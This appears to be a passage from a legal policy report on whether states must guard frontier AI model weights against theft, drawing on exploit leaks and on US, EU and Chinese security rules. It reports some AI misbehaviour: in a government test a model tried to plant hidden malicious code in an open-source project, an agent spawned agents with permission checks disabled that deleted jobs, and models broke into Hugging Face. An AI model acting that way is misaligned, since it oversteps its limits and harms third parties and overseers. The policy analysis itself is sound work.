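In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company opened an internal investigation and gave Williams oversight of it. He kept stealing, Zero Day reports in a later article, and in June 2025 he signed another sale, worth $500,000, while the FBI was still investigating. By then the US government had known of the leak for eight months. It had warned the company and was looking for the thief, but a foreign claimant could reasonably ask why nobody had stopped senior staff from copying the code on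 their own in the meantime.

### Where the stolen code went

Officials say that others received the code, but they have not named anyone harmed by it. The Treasury said the broker resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US* (2026). Williams told the FBI he had recognized that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. Prosecutors said that the exploits were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims", according to The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*. A claimant would need stronger evidence than "likely", especially as the court papers do not identify what the exploits attacked.

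Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces an iPhone hacking kit of that name through three groups of users in 2025. A customer of a surveillance company used parts of it in February, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians in the summer, and criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency by the end of the year. The cofounder of the security firm iVerify called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found in its own analysis, also titled *Coruna*, that the kit contains an updated exploit from Operation Triangulation, an earlier campaign that Russian officials blamed on the NSA.

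None of this shows that Coruna came from Williams. Neither Google nor Kaspersky names Trenchant, and Google says it is unclear how the kit spread.

Tracing harm to stolen weights could be harder still. An exploit has to run on the victim's device, so analysts can recover the code and compare it with older samples, as Kaspersky did. A stolen model stays on the attacker's servers, so the victim sees only its output, such as a convincing email or new malicious code, and other models might have produced the same thing.

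### The choices between loss and harm

Several people made independent decisions between each loss and the eventual harm. The last column of the table shows the same chain for a hypothetical case in which a gang uses model weights to attack a hospital.

| Link in the chain | WannaCry | Trenchant | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret and lost the exploit | A company gave its manager access to the code | A developer stores weights that someone can copy |
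| Thief | Unknown | Williams | A hacker or an employee |
| Go-between | The Shadow Brokers published the exploit | Operation Zero resold the code | A broker, or nobody if the thief keeps the copy |
| Attacker | North Korean hackers added it to ransomware | Buyers whom officials have not named | A gang runs the model and picks a target |
| Victim | Organizations had not installed the patch | Unknown | A hospital may have had no patch to install |

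There is unusually good evidence of how much the loss of EternalBlue mattered in the case of WannaCry. The security company Symantec found that an almost identical version without EternalBlue had infected few computers when attackers used it between February and April 2017. Adding the stolen exploit apparently turned a minor nuisance into a worldwide emergency. The exploit's effect on NotPetya is less clear because NotPetya had a second way to spread.

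The later choices were also fairly predictable. Anyone who publishes a working exploit can expect criminals to use it, and The Record reports that Operation Zero lets its customers use what they buy for any kind of attack, including ransomware. A government that loses such a tool therefore has good reason to expect that someone will misuse it. A court might still treat the attacker's decision as breaking the legal link between the loss and the harm.

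If Britain had claimed compensation from the United States for the harm to its hospitals, the United States could have argued that Britain's own negligence should reduce the amount. The health service's IT agency had sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling organizations to install the patch, but the National Audit Office found that the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. The agency inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none passed, but it had no power to make them fix anything. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported.

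A hospital attacked with a stolen model might be in a stronger position if the model found a flaw that nobody knew about, because the hospital could not have ignored an alert about it.

### Whom governments blamed

In December 2017 the United States, Britain and several allies publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry. Two months later many of the same governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 and six Russian officers in 2020, and the European Union imposed sanctions over both attacks. North Korea and Russia denied involvement.

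After the Trenchant thefts, the United States again acted against the people who took and traded the code. It sanctioned Operation Zero under a previously unused law against stealing American trade secrets. A judge ordered Williams to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, according to Zero Day, although prosecutors had asked for $35 million. These measures treat the company and the United States as the injured parties and provide nothing for people abroad whose devices the buyers may have hacked.

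Some people blamed the United States for losing EternalBlue. Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Vladimir Putin, whose interior ministry had about a thousand computers hit by the attack, said that American intelligence services were the source of the virus. But neither Russia nor any other government is known to have made a legal claim over EternalBlue or Trenchant's code.

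### What the silence shows

To prove a customary duty, a claimant would want to cite states that demanded compensation after a leak and states that paid because they believed the law required it. Neither leak provides an example. The lack of an example from EternalBlue is especially unhelpful to the claimant because a state agency held the exploit, so attributing the conduct to a state would not have been an obstacle.

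The silence is much weaker evidence that no duty exists. In its 2018 conclusions on identifying customary law, the International Law Commission said that a failure to react can be evidence that states accept a practice as lawful, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Probably neither condition held in 2017. The United States did not confirm that EternalBlue was its own, and most governments knew only what they read in the press.

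Governments also had non-legal reasons to keep quiet. Britain shares intelligence with the United States, and its agencies are potential customers of Trenchant, which sells to the Five Eyes countries. A state with its own hacking tools would also be reluctant to argue that whoever loses one must pay for the damage. That concern may explain why Russia kept quiet too, since it had little reason to avoid offending the United States.

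As far as is known, the injured states did not claim reparation from North Korea or Russia either. Denmark could have taken up Maersk's losses with Moscow and apparently did not. Hardly any government believes the NotPetya attack was lawful, so a state's failure to claim compensation does not show that it accepts the conduct as lawful. States seem to prefer to answer cyberattacks with public blame, criminal charges and sanctions. Their silence toward the United States fits that habit and is weak evidence of what they think a careless state owes. It would be stronger evidence if governments started to claim compensation from attackers and still asked nothing of the states that had lost the tools.

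### What the warning to Microsoft achieved

Because the NSA warned Microsoft, the company was able to patch the flaw a month before the exploit became public and 59 days before WannaCry. Any computer that installed the patch in that time was safe from EternalBlue. Without the warning, the Shadow Brokers would have given criminals a way into a vast number of Windows machines before a patch existed. Nobody knows how many attacks the warning prevented, but it was surely the most useful thing the agency did after the theft.

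The patch still came late, since the NSA could have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier. It also protected only the machines on which people installed it, and NotPetya was still infecting unpatched machines in June, 105 days after the patch. Coruna shows the same delay on phones. Apple fixed one of the flaws it uses in January 2024, and the suspected Russian group was exploiting that flaw against Ukrainians in the summer of 2025.

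A patch can stop a stolen exploit from working, but no update from the developer can reach a stolen copy of a model's weights. An exploit works only while a particular flaw stays open, which is why Williams's buyer promised him further payments if the code kept working, including $10,000 a month for support under one contract. A thief who has a model's weights needs no such support. If the thief uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software, the software's maker can fix that flaw, but the thief can use the model to look for another. If the model helps someone design a pathogen, there may be no flaw to patch.

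An early warning would still help after a theft of weights. The developer would still have its own copy, so it could work out what the thief can now do and use the same model to find weaknesses in important software first. Companies that make DNA to order could check their customers more carefully. But the NSA had to warn only one company, which could then send the same fix to its users everywhere. After a theft of weights, a government would have to warn many more people in many countries, and much of what they could do would take longer than installing an update. A quick warning would therefore make up for less of a government's carelessness with weights than with an exploit, which is a reason to expect more care before the theft.

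## The security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic: how much care is enough

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Security at that level should keep out criminal gangs but probably not a capable state's hackers. Both companies are American, so the reviews raise the question of how much care international law would require of the US government, if it owes other states a duty to keep the weights secure at all.

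### A rating and an admission

The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Faisal notes that Reuters could not verify the story. It is also unclear who did the reviews. Anthropic said that RAND did them without access to its internal systems, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) mentions RAND only as having written the standards. Outside reviewers can overlook both defenses and weaknesses, so the companies may be safer or less safe than their rating indicates. EconoTimes also points out that the rating describes the companies and not their models. A developer could protect its most dangerous model much better than its others, and the company's rating would not show it.

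Anthropic's own statements are stronger evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on the security of its weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary, Anthropic designed its current protections, called ASL-3, against criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. Their scope excludes sophisticated insiders and states using chains of novel zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher bar of defending against those attackers.

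A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so a court would probably believe what Anthropic says about itself. Its claims about its competitors deserve more caution, because it cannot know their security well and looks better if they are no more secure than it is.

In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its protections were meant to stop. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold his employer's code, was arguably a sophisticated insider. The new wording may simply have described more accurately what the protections could do. But a government that relies on a company's voluntary standard has to accept that the company can narrow it unilaterally.

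### What "a good Government" would do

The International Law Commission's commentary to Article 3 of its Prevention Articles gives the fullest account of the standard of care. A claimant could cite it on how much care a state owes even if the articles do not cover AI weights.

Under the commentary, care must be "proportional to the degree of hazard involved". For ultrahazardous activities, a state must apply "a much higher standard of care" in designing its policies and enforce them with more vigor. Because a procedure that was reasonable ten years ago may no longer be, states must also "keep abreast of technological changes and scientific developments".

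The Commission expects the care that "a good Government" would take, meaning one with a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor the activity. It expects more from a state with a developed economy and advanced institutions than from a poor one, though every state owes some minimum vigilance. The United States could hardly claim to lack the resources.

The Commission did not say how to measure proportionality, but a rough calculation shows the sums involved. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an estimate that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that figure is $200 billion, and a stolen model raised the annual chance of such an event by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected damage would be $20 billion a year. Better security that cut the chance of a theft this year from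 10 percent to 5 percent would then be worth about $1 billion. A government would have good grounds to require measures that cost $100 million, but not ones that cost $10 billion.

Most of these inputs are guesses, and a different guess about the stolen model could change the result a hundredfold. The calculation is still useful because it includes harm in every country. A government that considered only harm to its own citizens would require too little security, and the purpose of a duty to other states would largely be to correct that.

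### An ordinary model and a dangerous one

Suppose a developer holds two models. The ordinary model writes emails and routine code about as well as models that anyone can download. The dangerous model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks or making biological weapons.

If someone steals the ordinary model, the developer loses money and people abroad are hardly worse off. A careful government might apply its general cybersecurity rules and leave the rest to the company. Other states would have little to complain about, even if the security was poor.

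At least for cyberattacks, dangerous models already exist. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and other models, according to ai.rud.is. The testers removed the usual safeguards and gave the models internet access, which is roughly how a thief would run a stolen copy. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted on its own against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and in the most serious one it tried to insert hidden malicious code into an open-source project. In August OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

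It is less certain how much a theft would add to the danger. In April, after Anthropic announced an earlier version of Mythos, Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers thought smaller open models could already do much of the same work. If they were right, a defendant state could argue that even this model was closer to an ordinary model than its developer believed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already ties its security recommendations to what a model can do. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons of known types. It recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. These recommendations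 are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

A government could start from this policy, but it would have to add a threshold for cyberattacks, which the policy lacks. As written, a model that could help a gang shut down hospitals would not need SL4 unless it was also dangerous in one of the other ways the policy covers. Given the British test results, that omission is difficult to defend in a public rule.

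The government would also have to consider more than the products a company sells. ai.rud.is reports that Claude Fable 5, which the public can use, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation. The main difference is that Fable 5 has broader filters, which would not restrict a thief who took its weights. Anthropic's most capable model in August, known as Model 2, was not for sale, though the company's employees used it heavily. Withholding a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it but does not protect its weights from theft.

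### What each level would require

The table lists what a careful government might ask for. The measures come mainly from RAND's 2024 recommendations and Anthropic's list of its own controls. The checks and costs are mostly inference, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what it would cost to reach the next level.

| Level | What a government could require | How it could check | Likely cost and delay |
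|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Strong passwords and prompt software updates | A statement from the company | Very little |
| SL2 | Security keys for staff, access only where the job needs it | An ordinary commercial audit | Small, since most large firms do this already |
| SL3 | Few copies of the weights, two people to approve access, limits on outgoing data | Outside specialists attempt a theft | Months of work and some inconvenience for researchers |
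| SL4 | Weights encrypted even while in use, close vetting of staff and suppliers | Government hackers attempt a theft, inspectors visit data centers | Probably years, with slower research |
| SL5 | Completely isolated networks and purpose-built hardware | Intelligence agencies help design and test the system | About five years by RAND's 2024 estimate, and a loss of some uses of the model |

A government could reasonably require only SL2 for the ordinary model, but it should insist on SL3 at once for the dangerous one, because the measures exist and a large company can afford them.

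Anthropic says it already has several of these measures. ai.rud.is lists ten, including two-person approval for access to weights, limits on the rate of outgoing data, and hourly re-authentication for certain privileged accounts. Limiting the rate of outgoing data is cheap and suits weights particularly well because the file is so large. At ten megabits a second, a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to transfer, which gives defenders time to notice. A thief could compress the file or find another way out, so the limit helps only when combined with monitoring.

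Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten measures. Hiding weaknesses from thieves is sensible, but it also prevents the public and foreign governments from judging how well the measures work. The developer's own government can ask for the unredacted version and send people to test the measures. This costs very little, and a government that didn't do it could hardly call itself diligent about a dangerous model.

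The risk report also gives inspectors some idea of where to look. In one incident, an employee set an AI agent to work on computers with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic discovered them only after one had deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody stole any weights, but Anthropic's monitoring still does not cover everything that happens on such computers. Requiring full coverage would be more useful than an instruction to "reach SL3".

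SL4 would cost far more, and its biggest drawback might be delay. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, says the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that this could slow model development. The public would bear some of the harm from any delay, since hospitals and software makers also use these models to find their own weaknesses.

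A short delay would not be ruinous. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has put off its next frontier training run until at least January 2027, so a leading developer can evidently choose to wait. Several years at SL5's pace would be more damaging, particularly if foreign competitors did not wait.

Even the most expensive security might fail. Suspected China-linked hackers have breached several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). A government that could not keep such attackers out of its own networks could fairly say that it cannot guarantee that a company will keep them out, but that argument would not help it if an ordinary gang had taken the weights.

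### If no developer meets SL4

A state's obvious defense would be to cite Anthropic's remark that nobody meets the higher bar. The Commission describes the standard as what is "generally considered to be appropriate and proportional to the degree of risk". If no developer has reached SL4, and no government has made one do so, it is hard to argue that SL4 is generally considered appropriate. The law also does not require the impossible. The Trail Smelter arbitrators discussed a Swiss case in which the court refused to order the removal of every danger from a shooting range, and a court might take the same view of a data center.

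Competition is also a problem. Anthropic's policy describes a "collective action problem" in which careless developers would set the pace of development if careful ones stopped to improve their protections while others carried on. A government can solve this at home by imposing one rule on all its developers, but it cannot do so for developers abroad. It might say that strict rules would only give the lead to a country with worse security.

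The Commission's articles also give this defense some support. Article 10 lists factors for states to weigh when they negotiate over a hazardous activity, including the cost of prevention and the standards that the affected state applies to comparable activities. A court deciding whether a state had breached its duty would not have to follow that list, but it could hardly ignore that the claimant accepted SL2 from its own developers.

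The claimant would stress the other half of the Commission's phrase, "proportional to the degree of risk". An entire industry can be careless. The classic statement of this is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case about coal barges lost in a storm. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their masters missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Tug companies did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

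The reasoning in the American judgment about tugs suits frontier AI, although one American judgment does not make international law. General practice in frontier AI is the practice of a handful of companies in a few countries. If their habits set the standard, the states that benefit most from the industry would in effect decide how much danger everyone else must accept. Using their practice as the standard would also be circular, because developers fall short of SL4 partly because no government requires it, and governments could then cite that shortfall as their reason for not requiring it.

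Hand's word "available" limits the argument, however. A radio was cheap, and the owners could have bought one the same week. SL4 cannot be bought that way because it combines many measures, some of which engineers are still developing. A court therefore could not reasonably fault a state in December 2026 merely because its developers had not reached SL4, or SL5, which is even further off.

The defense covers much less than it appears to. It does not excuse the absence of any measure that was available and would have helped, such as requiring a second person to approve copying weights, and it does not excuse a failure to plan. If SL4 takes several years, a good government would set a date for it, check progress and pay for some of the research. Rosen thinks the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist help, which only the government can give. A state that had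 done all this would have a strong defense if a theft occurred before the work was finished. The difficulty of the work would not excuse a state that had done nothing.

A more drastic answer is that a company that cannot protect a dangerous model should not have one. The government could require it to delay training, or to keep the weights offline until it has better security. Anthropic's policy includes a similar commitment for when the company has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. It will then delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. But international law would probably not require a state to go this far in ordinary cases. Under the ILC Prevention Articles, an affected state cannot veto a lawful activity, and a court would be reluctant to forbid a model that also does a great deal of good. A ban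 on holding the weights seems justified only for a model that could readily help someone start an epidemic. In that case, if no company in the industry has good security, that is a reason to impose the ban rather than an excuse for not doing so.

All this concerns attackers with the resources of a state. For people in a third country, criminals may be the more immediate danger, since a gang that steals weights is likely to use them for extortion, while an intelligence service may prefer to keep its copy secret. SL3 ought to stop such gangs. The most damaging finding in the reviews may therefore be that security was "just below" SL3, because the defense that nobody meets the standard does not apply to measures that a developer could adopt within months.

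### Do published warnings raise the duty?

The US government has had several warnings. In 2025 a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* concluded that neither data centers nor AI developers could stop a state from stealing weights. A former OpenAI researcher told the report's authors about two vulnerabilities, one of which staff had already raised on the company's internal messaging system. In August 2026 more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI-enabled attacks could soon threaten hospitals and other organizations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The next month CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from a small Indian firm had broken into OpenAI. The break-in suggests that an intruder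 needs less than a state's resources to get inside, though it doesn't show that the researchers could have reached the weights.

A warning does not create a duty, and warnings as general as these would probably matter little under the Corfu Channel principle. They matter more under the no-harm principle, because a government that has read them cannot claim the danger was unforeseeable.

Credible warnings about a developer's security would mainly require the government to find out more. The International Law Commission describes due diligence partly as a state's reasonable efforts to inform itself, and failing to investigate is less reasonable after a credible warning. If inspectors then confirm that the developer's security is poor, the government knows of a specific problem and must act on it. If they find that the warning was exaggerated, the government can cite that finding if another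 state later claims it was negligent.

A former official's opinion in a newspaper should also count for less than an admission by the company that holds the weights. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her advice is informed, but a government may reasonably disagree with it. To reasonably disagree with Anthropic's description of its own protections, a government would need to have checked them and found them better than Anthropic says.

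A warning from a possible victim would carry particular weight if it included a specific request. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing threat to China's infrastructure. Chen did not allege that anyone had used them against China, and there is no sign that his warning included a request for the United States to guard the weights better. The warning is evidence that a foreign government fears these models, but it falls well short of the repeated complaints about a named ship that American diplomats made to Britain in 1862.

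Treating warnings as evidence might discourage companies from publishing them. Anthropic did not have to disclose which attackers it cannot stop, and a government worried about foreign claims might prefer that it had not. The best protection against this is for a government to require the same information privately, so that it does not depend on what companies choose to publish. A court could also treat a published admission as a reason to examine what the government did next, without counting the publication itself against the government.

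Responsibility would then depend largely on how much time the government had to act. If someone had stolen a dangerous model on 5 December 2026, nobody could have blamed the US government for failing to act on a newspaper report published the day before. But the government would have had almost four months since Anthropic's risk report, long enough to read the full version, send in testers and order any missing SL3 measures that the company could install quickly.

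## National laws that require developers to secure weights

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to protect them against theft. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish their security practices and follow them. China relies on general cybersecurity rules, and no US federal statute sets a security standard for weights. Under the *Alabama* award, a state cannot use its own weak laws as an excuse. Enforcing a strong law, however, would be good evidence that the state had taken proper care.

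### What a regulator should do

Articles 5 and 6 of the ILC Prevention Articles describe how a state should supervise a dangerous private business. The articles may not cover weights, but they are a useful benchmark.

When a private company runs the activity, the International Law Commission limits the state's obligation to setting up an appropriate regulatory framework and applying it. Officials must monitor the company but do not have to take part in its daily operations. In its commentary, the Commission describes this monitoring as the kind of inspection that states generally carry out on hazardous activities.

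Under Article 6, the company needs the state's permission before it starts, and again before a major change such as the large-scale use of new technology. Existing businesses get time to comply. If a company breaks the conditions, the state must respond, by withdrawing permission if necessary. Applied to AI, this would mean that a company needs a license to hold the weights of a dangerous model, and that the state decides again when the company trains a much stronger one.

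A company may write its own risk assessment, but the International Law Commission presumes that the state will designate an authority to evaluate it and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

Mitch and colleagues arrived at similar requirements by studying what worked in seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that four elements mattered: a capable institution in charge, clear security requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. A court could use these findings to judge whether a government's rules had a realistic chance of working, though the findings do not establish what states owe one another.

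### The attacker in Europe's code

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to give each model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The duty applies to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU, including American ones.

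"Adequate" is vague, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, makes it more precise. The code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it that year.

A company that follows the code must name the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include outsiders roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. RAND used almost the same attacker to define SL3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also sets SL3 as the minimum in its sample policy for developers.

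The code is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's standard. It defines insider threats to include senior managers, senior researchers and industrial spies who get hired, as well as accidental leaks and models that copy themselves out. Anthropic might struggle to show that its current protections meet the code's goal, because they are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders.

The company must also plan for "other expected threat actors". Any leading developer has reason to expect foreign intelligence services to target it, so the phrase could be read as requiring more than SL3. But the company writes the goal itself, and the code does not expressly require it to withstand an attack by a state.

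According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies must keep a register of every place they store weights, set alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. They must also check staff backgrounds and review who has access at least every six months. A company can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective.

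A model is exempt if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. States tolerate open release, which suggests a similar threshold for an international duty.

Models that companies use only internally may be a more troubling gap. The code covers weights before release, but the act is mainly about models that a company places on the European market, so a developer that kept its strongest model for its own researchers might not owe the duty for that model.

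### How Europe would find out

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) caps fines for intentional or negligent violations at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

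The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has started to use the powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them.

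Checking the answers is harder. The procedural rules that the European Commission adopted in July provide for access to models through programming interfaces, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). That access can show what a model can do, but not who could copy its weights. Under the code, a company needs regular outside reviews of its security only if its own expertise is inadequate, so a company that overestimates its security team could skip the review that would have corrected the mistake.

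The office is also small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. The experts who led the drafting of the security chapter had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit. A report by the campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising these models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

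Europe depends on companies to report leaks themselves. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, after they become aware of it. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the incident. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have one less reason to conceal a breach.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The incident was not a theft of weights and happened just before the enforcement powers began, but it suggests that a regulator may learn of a leak no sooner than the press does.

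### California and New York: keep your own promises

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable measures to protect model weights from theft, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a less demanding law, SB 53.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer. The act sets no minimum level of security.

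SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework as well as publish it. If the company promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights and then lets one person do it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company can later weaken that promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would probably have allowed Anthropic to narrow its footnote on insiders, as it did in May 2025, if the company had explained the change.

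Under the reporting rule, a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. A company that discovers a theft before anyone has used the copy, when a warning would be most useful, apparently has no duty under this rule to report it.

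New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version required companies to report theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act follows California's law much more closely, so it probably has the same gap. Its reporting deadline is shorter than California's, though. Companies have 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

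Neither state requires an outside audit. Both legislatures considered requiring one but dropped the idea, and now ask companies only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS reports that a bill recently approved in Illinois, SB 315, does require third-party evaluation.

### China

China has no known statute that specifically protects model weights. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to guard against data theft and leaks, with fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases. Reporting rules in force since November 2025 give most companies four hours to report a fairly serious incident, a much shorter limit than any in Europe or the United States. A theft of frontier weights would probably qualify, since financial loss is one of the criteria.

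China also comes closest to requiring permission, since developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. But the process mostly concerns the chatbots' output, so a model could pass even if its weights were stored on a poorly protected server.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not giving foreigners access through websites or apps. Technology already public through open release is exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

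An export control restricts companies that want to send a model abroad, but it does little to stop thieves, who bypass the licensing process. Officials could make good security a condition of a license, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the draft requires it. The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse as one aim, so China at least accepts that a model can be dangerous in the wrong hands.

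| Law | Who must comply | What it demands | If weights leak | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of the most capable models in the EU | Adequate security, roughly SL3 under the code | Report within 5 days | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it | Report within 15 days, if someone dies or is hurt | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
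| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | Report within 72 hours, probably with the same limit | New state office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Companies that run networks | General network security | Report within hours, if serious | Cyberspace authorities | 10 million yuan |

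### Washington in December 2026

The US government wants developers to secure their weights, but no general federal rule requires it. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for preventing American technology from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". But CSIS describes the administration's approach as firmly deregulatory. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch federal law that would override them.

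Anthropic's Mythos model, which reportedly found thousands of software flaws on its own, made the US administration more concerned about safety. Officials considered requiring review of such models before release, but the order they issued in June 2026 made it voluntary, although five leading developers have agreements that let a federal center test their models. In the same month, however, the government used export controls to stop people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable.

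These tests may weaken the government's legal position, because they show it what a thief could do with the model. If the government then leaves security to the company, another state could accuse it of knowing the risk and failing to act.

According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The design resembles the strictest option that Mitch and colleagues describe, in which a Commerce Department institute would inspect developers, try to break into their systems and suspend the operations of those that did not comply.

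Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than legislation Congress was already considering. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and evaluators would not need a license. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

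In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The rules include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. None of these is a security standard for weights, but an evaluator inside a laboratory could check how it stores its weights. That would come much closer to inspection than anything in SB 53.

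Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, so a federal law is now more likely. It would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). For now, most American law on weight security is state law.

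The United States could cite those state laws in its defense, because international law treats the acts of a country's states and provinces as the country's own. But the federal government would struggle to offer California's law as proof of its diligence if it had gone to court to strike that law down.

### When the company marks its own work

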